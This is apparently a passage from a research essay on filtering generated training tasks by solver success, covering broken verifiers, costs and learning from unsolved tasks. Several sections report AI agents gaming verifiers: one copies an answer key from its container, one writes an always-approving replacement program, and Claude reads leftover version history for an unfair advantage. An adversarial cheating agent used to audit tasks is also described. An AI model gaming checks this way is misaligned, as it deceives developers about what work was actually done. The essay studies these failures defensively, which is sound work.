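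More attempts help up to a point. With 100 attempts, the filter keeps nearly all of the hard tasks, and the broken share of the discards rises to 73%. That share can't go higher, because the solver fails every attempt at both the 270 impossible tasks and the 100 sound tasks beyond its ability, and 270 is 73% of 370.

If those two numbers were swapped, 270 tasks would be sound but beyond the solver and 100 would be impossible. The solver would produce the same record of passes and failures, so its pass rates can't distinguish this pool from the first one. The filter would also discard the same number of tasks, but with enough attempts, only 27% of the discards would be broken. To interpret a failure, a developer has to know something else about the pool, such as how often the generator makes mistakes and how difficult its tasks are meant to be.

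### Failures with a common cause

All of these figures are valid only if attempts fail independently. Anthropic warns that they may not, for example when a memory shortage or leftover files affect several attempts at once. A missing tool or a time limit too short for the solver also makes attempts fail together.

Suppose such a problem affects a share c of the tasks and makes every attempt at them fail. Then

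chance of a false discard = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^k

If c is 10%, a task that the solver would normally pass half the time has a 10% chance of being discarded, and raising k from 16 to 100 doesn't change that. In the pool above, the filter would discard 473 tasks instead of 414. The additional discards would include 50 of the ordinary tasks, and the share of discarded tasks that are broken would fall from 65% to 58%. The developer would learn more from a few attempts with a different time limit, tool set or agent program than from another hundred under the same conditions.

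Failures also cluster because some tasks are much harder for a given model than others. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a small coding agent that solves about one repository task in five. If it had the same 20% chance on every task, eight runs on a set of 128 would leave about 21 unsolved. It actually left 83 unsolved and solved 10 in every run. A developer who chose the number of runs, k, from the model's average success rate would badly underestimate how many tasks the filter would discard. All 128 tasks had a reference fix that passed, which rules out some faults but not hidden requirements. Nguyen also found that tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together, so a single problem could remove many tasks from a pipeline at once.

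Failures on many tasks can share a cause in the software that runs the attempts. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) describes an inspection of 400 generated tasks for simulated robots, of which only 35 had a complete successful run. For 127 of the 249 multi-step tasks, the main obstacle was that the system did not yet fully support the task's goals or actions. A filter that required a success would have discarded 365 tasks, many of them because of this missing support.

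A faulty verifier can also make a solvable task look unsolved. In *TinyV* (2025), a rule-based verifier accepted no answer for 50% of the mathematics problems in a training run, while a language model that checked the answers accepted none for only 35%. On these figures, the solver had correctly answered about three in ten of the apparently unsolved problems. More attempts would probably change the result for few of these, because the rule-based verifier would usually keep rejecting answers of the same form.

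### Whether an unsolved task is usually broken

Terminal-Bench 3 offers a partial test of Anthropic's rule of thumb that a task is most often broken if a frontier model fails all 100 attempts. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited 125 unsolved tasks, and 78 passed every check. Even if the other 47 were all broken, they would make up only 38% of the unsolved tasks.

Ordinary attempts had all failed, so they could not have separated these groups. The record of 28,801 runs also included three kinds of control: 1,605 runs that tested the author's solution, 1,309 with an empty submission, and 4,668 in which an agent was told to pass by any available route. The first kind exposed the broken solutions, and the last helped find the tasks that could be passed only by cheating.

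The figure of 78 is uncertain because most of those tasks were checked with only one run of the author's solution. The threshold for attributing failures to infrastructure matters little, since nearby values changed the label of only one to three tasks. But the checks do not establish why the agents failed. An agent might spend its whole attempt installing software and never reach the intended problem.

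Terminal-Bench 3 also had fewer attempts per task than the 100 in Anthropic's rule, with about 33 ordinary attempts on average, spread over various agents. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 33 times in a row 18% of the time. Some of the 78 unsolved tasks may therefore be ones that agents solve rarely. With 100 attempts, agents would have solved those tasks, and a larger share of the remaining unsolved tasks would have been broken.

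A more serious problem is that a task can pass all these checks and still reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this fault in SWE-Gym, a training collection mined from GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each condition a correct fix had to satisfy. If either model suspected that a condition would reject correct work, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

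Zhang and colleagues then looked at a sample of 512 tasks that a small 9-billion-parameter model had attempted eight times each. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% were flawed in this way, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels from another project show a similar contrast, at 61% and 21%.

Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding a missing requirement to the issue text. On the repaired tasks that passed the audit, the small model's score rose by an average of 2.1 passes out of eight. Unchanged tasks that they measured again showed no average rise. One task went from zero passes to seven after they added a single sentence, so the model had already been capable of that task and had lacked only a fact.

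These results support Anthropic's rule, even under conditions that should be unfavourable to it. Most of the tasks that the small model never solved in eight attempts had faulty tests, although a model that small should also fail many tasks because of its own limits. Each of these tasks also had a reference fix that passed, so the checks on Terminal-Bench 3 could have missed the same fault, and some of the 78 surviving tasks may well have it.

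Still, the two collections probably differ, because their tasks come from different sources. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites on which to train web agents. Automated checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Suppose a solver fails every infeasible task and also 20% of the feasible ones. Before the repairs, 84% of the tasks it failed would be infeasible, and afterwards only 22%. With the same solver and the same rule, "most often broken" would therefore be true of the failed tasks only before the repairs.

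Terminal-Bench 3 is closer to the repaired collection. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide by one of the researchers behind the audit, describes how people write and review Terminal-Bench tasks. The best ones start from a problem that the author met at work, and Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves. People can still end up writing impossible tasks. According to Bercovich, many authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until the agent fails, which makes the task less solvable without making the work harder. Review catches some of these tasks. Among 349 rejected submissions that agents had attempted, about 42% had a pass rate of 0.2 or less.

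Raw generated tasks usually get no such review, so one would expect more of the failures on them to come from faults in the tasks. The available measurements fit this, but they don't prove it. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the paper that presents the TMax collection, reports results for Gemini 3 Flash on 250 tasks from that collection, with eight attempts at each. The model solved 49% of them on a single attempt, 57% within four and 60% within eight. Going from four attempts to eight therefore solved only about one in 14 of the remaining tasks. If each of those had been a hard task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, four more attempts would have solved nearly one in five.

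Ivison and colleagues interpret this flat curve as a sign of difficulty rather than luck. The curve does make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the unsolved 40%, but impossible tasks would flatten it just as much as very hard ones. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be infeasible.

On the same test, Gemini solved 95% of a sample from Endless Terminals within eight attempts. Those tasks had all survived o3's filter, so the result is little evidence about the half that o3 never solved. Endless Terminals describes the discarded tasks as underspecified or invalid but reports no audit of them. Many were probably broken, given the SWE-Gym and web results. The share could be 50% or 90%, and reading a random 100 of the discarded tasks would estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

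### Clues in the failed attempts

A pass rate leaves out most of the information in the attempts. Bercovich's warning signs include many attempts reaching the same wrong answer, the pass rate swinging widely after a tiny change such as preinstalling a library, and agents failing at something other than what the task's author said was difficult.

One of the TMax tasks that Yao and colleagues examined shows why agreement among failed attempts is suspicious. The agent had to analyse a DNA sequence and report the position of the largest peak in its frequency spectrum. The correct position was 50,000, but the verifier expected 10,000, where the peak was only about a quarter as high, because its author had assumed that one frequency would always dominate. An agent that does the analysis properly therefore fails. If 16 attempts all gave 50,000, a developer would have good reason to check the verifier,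 whereas 16 different wrong answers would suggest that the task is hard. Agreement doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong, since models can share a misconception.

Bercovich also suggests temporarily telling the agent which method to use. If the agent then passes, the hard part was choosing the method, and the verifier at least accepts solutions that use it. If the agent still fails, the verifier should be checked more closely. When an author and a reviewer disagree about whether the instruction leaves something out, they can add the disputed fact and run the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was mostly testing whether the agent would guess that fact.

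Language models can do some of this reading, but they raise false alarms. On one difficult task, a model judged the instruction insufficient because a test assumed a person would be under three metres tall. Bercovich concludes that a human still needs to look at the attempts. This is practical for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, but much less so for a training collection with a million.

Reviewing failed runs won't reveal faulty tasks that agents pass. Submissions that Terminal-Bench rejected because agents could cheat the verifier had a mean pass rate of 0.41, which most solvability filters would accept.

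### Successes that prove little

A pass shows only that the verifier accepted the result. In the pool of 1,000 tasks, agents can pass 30 by a shortcut. The filter removes hundreds of the other tasks but almost none of these 30, so their share rises from 3% to 5%.

Shortcut tasks can affect training more than their number suggests. Suppose the learner has the same chance of success as the solver and makes eight attempts at each task. The attempts then include both successes and failures 94% of the time for a shortcut task, and 34% of the time for a hard task with a 5% success rate. In one pass through the collection, the 30 shortcut tasks would produce about 28 of these mixed groups and the 56 surviving hard tasks about 19, so the learner would get more practice at shortcuts than at hard problems.

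Weak verifiers are very common in raw generated tasks. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine their raw tasks before repair, and it judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer. Yao and colleagues reported 40.4% for TMax using an older model, so the count depends a good deal on the judge. These judgements concern what a verifier would accept, and an agent may still do the work honestly even when the verifier doesn't enforce it.

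A solver's pass doesn't always show that a task can be solved. In one attempt that Yao and colleagues describe, an agent had to recover scrolling text from a video. Its reconstruction scored 0.37 for similarity to the original, and passing required 0.85. The agent could read the answer key inside the container, so it copied the key and received full marks. In another attempt, the agent had to imitate a program that compares software versions. The program was faulty and approved everything the agent tried, so the agent wrote a replacement that also approved everything, and it passed. A solvability filter would have counted either attempt as proof that the task could be solved.

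A solver can also pass the tests with a wrong fix without cheating. On SWE-Gym tasks that had survived their audit, Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests. They counted a fix as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a further test showed that it had broken something. By this strict standard, 26.1% were wrong, and the status of another 37.3% was unclear. The share of wrong fixes was between 19% and 36% whether the model passed a task once in eight attempts or every time, so a high pass rate did not make an individual success more trustworthy.

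The harm from this kind of error is uncertain. The tasks have correct solutions, so a filter should keep them. The fault lies in rewarding the wrong fixes. When the researchers added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, the trained model's scores on other benchmarks did not change detectably.

A filter that requires at least one success also keeps many tasks whose tests are too strict, because a solver sometimes guesses the hidden requirement. The small model never solved 77 of the 512 tasks in the researchers' sample. After the researchers replaced those 77 with tasks that the model sometimes solved, the new set still contained 97 tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes.

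A pass can also be uninformative because the solver relied on memory. OpenAI gives an example from the 31 almost impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. The task came from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1 and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

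OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, including a chat version of GPT-5.2, about tasks in the benchmark. The chat version reproduced the key change in one task's original fix after seeing a short piece of the task's description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only another task's identifier, recited details of the task and its fix. When tasks come from public code, a strong solver's success may therefore show only that the answer was in its training data. A learner that hasn't memorized the answer has only the incomplete description to work from and may never pass.

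A solver can't remember a published fix for a task written from scratch, but a weaker version of the problem could arise when the same model writes and solves the task. A model that chose the name summary.csv for the private sheet of the log-file task may well choose it again as the solver, and pass a task that a different model would fail. A solver from another developer would test the instruction better. Solvers can also benefit from traces of earlier attempts. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

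### Checking how the solver succeeded

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible or badly specified. As a practical rule, Reflection still discards terminal tasks that a strong model fails in all k attempts. A judge model then checks the successful attempts for signs of cheating and for problems, such as missing tools, that may have interfered with the intended solution.

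Reviewing a solver's successful runs reveals a shortcut only if the solver took it. Reflection therefore also runs an adversarial agent on each terminal task. The agent receives a catalogue of known kinds of cheating and tries to earn full marks with incomplete or incorrect work. Reflection removes every task where the agent succeeds.

Software tasks go through a more detailed version of this check. Before seeing the hidden tests, a judge writes down what the description and the existing code require. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to build a faulty solution that passes. The faulty solution may rely only on information the solver would have, because the learner could not discover a trick that requires knowing the hidden tests. A second judge checks whether the tests are too strict and, where practical, writes a reasonable alternative solution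 to see whether they reject it, much as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did.

Checking continues during training. Reflection grades software submissions in a separate environment so an agent can't tamper with the grader directly. A judge also gives no reward to passing solutions it identifies as cheats. When a new kind of cheating appears, Reflection removes the tasks that allowed it.

The benefit of checking depends on how accurate the judges are. Suppose a check removes 80% of the shortcut tasks that survived the filter in the pool of 1,000, and wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones. The number of shortcut tasks falls from 30 to 6, or from 5% of the collection to about 1%, and 28 sound tasks are lost. That loss is acceptable if the 28 are ordinary tasks, but it matters more if judges tend to mistake unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating, because those may be more common on hard tasks.

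Removing a task because its verifier is weak throws away an instruction and an environment that may be good. Ivison and colleagues try to save them by giving GPT-5.6 Sol each faulty task with a diagnosis and having it write a repaired version. But Bercovich warns that a change made to stop cheating can make the task impossible, and advises running the normal solution again after every fix.

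## Whether discarding unsolved tasks limits what a model can learn

A solvability filter discards every task that the reference solver never passes, even when nothing is wrong with the task, so the model being trained loses whatever it might have learned from it. Gandhi and colleagues write that the filter in their own pipeline "introduces a capability ceiling" because it removes every task that o3 never solves. They expect the ceiling to rise as stronger models replace o3, but they think that relying on a frontier model limits how well such a pipeline can train agents on truly novel problems.

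### Where the ceiling lies

The filter keeps any task the solver passes at least once in k attempts. The ceiling is therefore the solver's best performance across those attempts, which may be well above its usual performance. For example, if the solver passes 50 of 100 filtered tasks every time, 30 in half of its attempts, and 20 in one attempt out of ten, its average pass rate is 67%. A learner that came to pass all 100 reliably would be much better at these tasks than the solver.

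Discarding unsolved tasks can still leave a model much to learn. In DeepSeek's pipeline, the solver was also the model being trained, yet a closely related model succeeded in only 12% of single attempts at a sample of the tasks the filter kept.

The ceiling hardly matters when the learner is much weaker than the solver. The strongest model that Gandhi and colleagues trained, which has 8 billion parameters, still failed about four in ten attempts at held-out tasks that o3 could solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved only one of the four easy tasks within five attempts. It got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% of the benchmark tasks it never solved and ran out of turns on 26%, with some overlap. On about half, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in a specialised field it knew little about, such as cryptanalysis. The model could work on all of these weaknesses with tasks that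 o3 can solve.

Discarding unsolved tasks limits learning most when the learner is the strongest model available. No better solver exists, so the filter keeps only tasks that the learner already solves occasionally. Training can make it solve those tasks reliably, but the filter has removed every task that requires something the model has never done.

Even then, the filter is only part of the cause. A learner trained with plain GRPO gains nothing from a task while every attempt fails, so keeping such tasks would change little at first. Discarding them does harm if the learner would have started to pass them later in training, or if the developer has a training method that can use them while the learner still fails them.

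### What a small model learned from problems it never solved

The best evidence that such a method exists comes from the 147 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B failed 64 times each. Ordinary training on the full set of 2,000 problems left most of them unsolved. Zhu and Han then tried to teach the model with these problems alone, using partial solutions from a stronger model.

DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher, wrote a solution to each problem as a list of steps. The 11 problems it got wrong were dropped, and the 128 with the shortest text were kept from the rest. The small model could see the first few steps of a solution as a hint, but had to write a complete solution itself.

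Within eight attempts, the model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems without a hint, 34.0% when given the first quarter of the solution, 53.6% with half, and 85.4% with the whole solution. Hints can therefore turn a problem on which every attempt fails into one on which some succeed, as GRPO requires.

The model has to manage without hints in the end, so the training must withdraw them. Zhu and Han's method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, stores one number for each problem, g, which is the longest hint the model may still receive. For a problem with a ten-step solution, it works as follows:

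1. At the start, g is 10.
2. Each time the problem comes up, the trainer picks a hint length between 0 and g, with every length equally likely, and shows the model that many steps.
3. The model makes eight attempts, and GRPO updates it in the usual way.
4. If the average reward is at least 0.5, which means that about half the attempts succeeded, g falls to the hint length just used. Otherwise g stays the same.

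The chance of getting no hint is 1/(g + 1). It starts at 9% and rises to 20% when g is 4 and 100% when g is 0. The limit never goes back up after a failure, because the model is improving and may well succeed next time. An earlier method, AdaBack, lengthens its hints after failures. By the end of training, AdaBack gave no hint in about 40% of cases, compared with about 60% for the new method.

The table shows average scores on nine tests, all taken without hints. It also shows how often the model solved 22 held-out problems that it had likewise failed 64 times before training.

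| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average of nine tests | 22 held-out unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 23.9% |
| Imitating the teacher's solutions to the 128 | 39.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture of hint lengths on the 128 | 45.2% | 25.6% |
| AdaBack on the 128 | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Monotone Frontier Curriculum on the 128 | 47.3% | 31.8% |

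The model also learned to solve more problems, not just to solve the same ones more reliably. On 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, ordinary GRPO raised pass@256 from 57.8% to 60.0%, while the new method raised it to 70.0%. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, also had a higher average score with the new method than with ordinary GRPO (34.0% compared with 31.3%).

These results are a strong argument against permanently discarding every problem the learner fails, but much weaker evidence against filtering with a strong solver. The teacher had solved all 128 problems, so a filter with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its reference solver would have kept them all. The hints raised the limit on what the small model could learn from its own ability to the teacher's, but the 11 problems that the teacher got wrong were still beyond that limit.

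It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the problems and how much from the teacher. The model trained on all 2,000 problems received no hints. The imitation run shows that copying the teacher's solutions is not enough, but Zhu and Han did not try giving hints on problems the model could sometimes solve. Training on the smaller set also allowed far more practice on each problem. With 128 problems per step, each one came up 1,200 times, compared with about 77 times in the set of 2,000.

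The problems were also unusually clean. Zhu and Han had already removed multiple-choice questions, problems whose answers would be hard to check, and any problem for which DeepSeek-R1, another strong model, had given a wrong solution. Unsolved tasks from an unfiltered generator would include many more broken ones.

Zhu and Han have not tried the method on agent tasks, where hints are harder to use. The first steps of a terminal solution change the container, so the trainer has to run them or describe them. Hints also share the weakness of CLI-Universe's hint test. If a hint revealed the file name missing from the log-file task, the learner might eventually remember it and pass without the hint, and the training record would show a hard task successfully learned.

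### Learning from failures without a stronger model

A frontier developer has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether better training algorithms could take a teacher's place. The model was given a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long, and had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, never found the right path.

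Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods: a variant of GRPO, two that gave credit to individual steps of reasoning, and one that rewarded the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. All four ended with a success rate of zero. On a smaller network, with three branches of three points, the model began with a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods worked.

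The methods that credit individual steps failed because they also need some attempts to succeed. To value a step, they have a model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compare the success rates. If every continuation fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried using stronger models for the continuations, including one that solved about 65% of the hard puzzles by itself. Steps then received different values, but the model being trained still never solved the puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

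Other researchers have had more success by learning from the failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a wrong answer a reward of −1 and do not subtract the group's average. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, training then makes the model less likely to repeat those answers, whereas GRPO would ignore them. In one experiment, they updated a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its level before this training. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

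The researchers reason that a problem solved once in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256. Further training on it can't raise pass@256, but does make the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. However, the model could probably already solve many of the problems it had just failed eight times, so the result is better evidence about rarely solved problems than about impossible ones. The researchers also followed problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

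*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's wrong answers as hints. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model is given a list of its answers, with a warning to avoid them, and makes eight more attempts. Any correct solutions replace some of the failures in the group. The method doesn't need solutions from a stronger model, which Tang and colleagues point out can be unavailable to a developer training a flagship model.

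An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the hints averaged 49.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.0% after ordinary GRPO. Eight extra attempts without the hints gave only 41.7%, so the gain came from the hints and not the extra attempts. With a smaller model, ordinary GRPO stopped reducing the number of unsolved problems after about 150 training steps, while training with hints continued to reduce it.

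Both methods make broken tasks more harmful. Under plain GRPO, a task that no attempt can pass has no effect on the model, but if failures count against the model, the same task trains it on false feedback. An agent that correctly counts the errors in app.log and saves them as errors.csv would learn to avoid correct work. If a mathematics problem has the wrong stored answer, the list of answers to avoid will probably include the right one. Developers who train on failures therefore need better evidence that the unsolved tasks are sound than developers who ignore those tasks.

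Both studies also used problems with short answers. Tang and colleagues expect that coding and tool-using agents would need a modified version, perhaps with summaries of failed attempts instead of the list of answers.

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a model called the proposer explores an environment, such as a set of simulated apps, then announces a task and carries it out. It saves the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end. The proposer's run shows that the final state can be reached, so no separate solver has to complete the task first. During training, the solver earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of saved subtask states it reached.

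This partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails, provided that some attempts get further than others. Suppose a failed attempt completes no subtasks half the time, one subtask 30% of the time and two subtasks 20% of the time. The chance that eight failed attempts all earn the same reward is

0.5^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.2^8 ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. With a simple pass or fail it would be 100%. A learner that never completes even one subtask still learns nothing.

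A 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way, with no human-written tasks, completed 59.7% of the test tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated apps. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%. Part of the proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver passes half the time and zero for tasks that it never passes, so the solver could probably pass most of the training tasks at least some of the time. The AppWorld scores are therefore weak evidence of how much an agent can learn from tasks that the solver never passes.

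### How quickly the ceiling goes out of date

The limit that a model solver sets on task difficulty lasts only until a better model arrives, which may be soon. The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%.

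Despite scores that low, some models had probably completed a few early levels slowly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level compares the number of actions a player takes with the number a good human player needs, and squares the ratio. A model that takes ten times as many actions therefore gets 1% for the level. Still, a filter that required a leading model to finish a whole game would presumably have discarded almost all of the games.

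Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's September results. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), 100% on an adapted one.

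| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ mainly in what information the model retains. In September's standard setup, it kept only the notes it wrote. The adapted setup preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose fivefold in July with similar changes, so the program around the model accounted for part of its apparent limit.

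If a developer had filtered a collection of such games with the best model of March and deleted the failures, models could have solved the deleted games by September. Storing the discarded tasks and retesting them avoids this loss. The example is a favourable case for retesting, though, because human players had shown that every game could be solved, whereas the tasks discarded from a generator's raw output include broken ones.

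### Whether harder skills can grow from solvable tasks

A defender of filtering can reply that discarding unsolved tasks does not limit the skills a model learns. A model that learns to search logs, write scripts and check its work on tasks it can solve may combine these skills to solve a task that no model has solved before.

Prakash and Buvanesh found this with their network puzzle. After the four methods failed, they kept the same algorithm and added an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points. The model then learned to solve the hard puzzles too. In a related experiment, a model trained only on the easier puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones, compared with about 85% for a model trained on both kinds.

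Training on solvable puzzles alone therefore produced most of the gain. The hard puzzles may account for the other 20 points, even though a filter based on the learner's initial attempts would have discarded all of them. Prakash and Buvanesh trained these two models as helpers for another method, not to compare them, so other differences between the runs could also have contributed.

The choice of easier puzzles mattered. When trained on networks with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. When trained on networks with branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither helped with the hard puzzles. When the researchers mixed all the sizes together, the model learned to solve the hard ones, and nobody had to pick the right difficulty. Training on a filtered collection can probably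 help a model solve tasks beyond its current ability only if the collection includes enough tasks just within that ability.

Zhu and Han's results also support the reply. On the 22 held-out problems, ordinary GRPO raised the success rate from 0.6% to 23.9%. Almost all of what the model learned in that training must have come from problems it could already solve sometimes. With the hints, the success rate reached 31.8%. Ordinary training thus produced about three quarters of the total improvement, though the test was very small.

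The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something similar happened on a much larger scale with its two earlier benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model generates new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the answers and trains on its successful reasoning, so it trains only on puzzles it has solved. As evidence that models had trained on such puzzles, the foundation reports that Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' colour numbering, which the prompt never mentioned. This shows the model had seen the format, but not that such a loop produced its scores.

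In the network puzzles and the ARC puzzles, the hard tasks closely resemble the easy ones. Prakash and Buvanesh chose their puzzle partly because it needs no outside knowledge. The reply is less convincing for a task that requires something no solvable task contains, such as an unfamiliar method of breaking a cipher. Practice with logs and scripts is unlikely to teach a model such a method.

### The missing experiment

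Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question for agent tasks. The experiment needs tasks that the solver never passed but that are known to be sound. A team could start with the discards from an existing pipeline. Endless Terminals, for example, discarded roughly 3,000 tasks. If between a tenth and a half of those are sound, a careful audit would leave 300 to 1,500.

The team would then train the same learner twice, once on only the tasks that passed the filter and once on those tasks plus the audited ones. Both runs would get the same amount of compute, so each attempt at an unsolved task would replace an attempt at a solvable one. Otherwise, the extra training could hide any harm from the added tasks.

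With plain GRPO, the unsolved tasks might lower the score slightly by using up attempts from which the model learns nothing. The team should therefore repeat both runs with a method that can learn from failures, such as hints or partial credit, and apply it to every task in both runs. Otherwise a gain could come from the method rather than the unsolved tasks, as it could in Zhu and Han's comparison.

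The learner also has to be about as strong as the solver. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on tasks filtered by o3 would probably do equally well in both runs, so the comparison would provide no evidence about frontier training. A small team could avoid this problem by using one modest model as both solver and learner, and a much stronger model only to help confirm that the discarded tasks are sound.

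The final tests should include tasks checked by people and some of the audited tasks that the learner never trained on. They should measure single-attempt success and pass@k for a large k, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that one can rise while the other falls. Several repetitions would be necessary because one more solved task raises the score by 1.1 points on a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

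A further run could include all the discarded tasks without an audit, as if the developer had turned the filter off. If that run produced a worse model than the filtered run, while the run with audited tasks produced a better one, the broken tasks would be causing the harm, and developers would gain more from better audits than from stronger solvers.

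## What solvability filtering costs in compute and labour

A filter that gives each of 1,000 generated tasks 16 attempts runs 16,000 attempts, about half of which it doesn't need. One success is enough to keep a task, so the pipeline can stop as soon as it gets one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempt j + 1 happens only when the first j have failed, which has probability (1 − p)^j. Adding these probabilities up to a limit of k attempts gives

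expected attempts = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

For a task that the solver can never pass, the number is k. The table applies this to the hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks.

| Type of task | Number | Attempts, limit of 16 | Attempts, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sound, hard | 100 | 1,120 | 1,990 |
| Sound, beyond the solver | 100 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| Broken, impossible to pass | 270 | 4,320 | 27,000 |
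| Broken, passable by a shortcut | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 8,140 | 40,090 |

With a limit of 16, 73% of the attempts go to the 370 tasks that the solver never passes.

A developer who stops the reference solver early can't estimate its pass rate on a task, because a task solved at the first attempt may be one that the solver always passes or one that it passes once in twenty tries. Selecting tasks within a certain range of pass rates requires the full set of attempts. Stopping early also leaves only one success per task to check for cheating or use as a training example. If the learner takes little compute to run, the developer can stop the reference solver early and then measure the learner's pass rate on the 586 tasks that remain. Eight attempts at each would add about 4,700 learner runs.

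Early stopping also takes longer, because each attempt has to wait for the previous one. Running attempts in batches of four avoids most of the delay and raises the total only to about 9,400.

Raising the limit from 16 to 100 attempts per task adds about 32,000 attempts and keeps about 43 hard tasks that the filter would otherwise discard, which is about 740 extra attempts for each task kept. Only about 870 of the extra attempts go to hard tasks, and the rest go to tasks that this solver will never pass.

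### What an attempt costs

In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report spending $105,933 on frontier agents over 28,801 runs, or $3.68 a run. If the 2,914 control runs without an agent cost nothing, the average for runs with an agent was $4.09. These averages cover different agents and include the cheating tests, but not the labour of the people who wrote and reviewed the tasks.

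At about $4 an attempt, filtering the pool costs $64,000 if every task gets all 16 attempts. Stopping early reduces this to about $32,600, or $56 for each task kept. Raising the limit to 100 attempts costs another $128,000, about $2,900 per rescued task. Attempts at hard tasks may cost more than the $4 average. Among Terminal-Bench tasks that agents had solved, the successful attempt with the fewest output tokens used a median of about 24,800 on hard tasks, twice as many as on easier ones.

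Other tasks and models are far cheaper. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can reason about what others know, reports costs of about $0.26 per run with GPT-5.4 and $0.002 with a small Gemini model. At $0.26 per run, the early-stopping filter would cost about $2,100 for the whole pool. *Agent World Model in the Wild* keeps costs down by using open-weight models and only six attempts per task.

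Running the environment sometimes takes more time than running the model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks that involve training a model, an agent's code took an average of 196 seconds to run on the original tasks and 14 seconds on synthetic versions with at most 200 data samples. At those averages, an attempt that runs code 20 times would spend over an hour on execution for an original task and under five minutes for a synthetic one.

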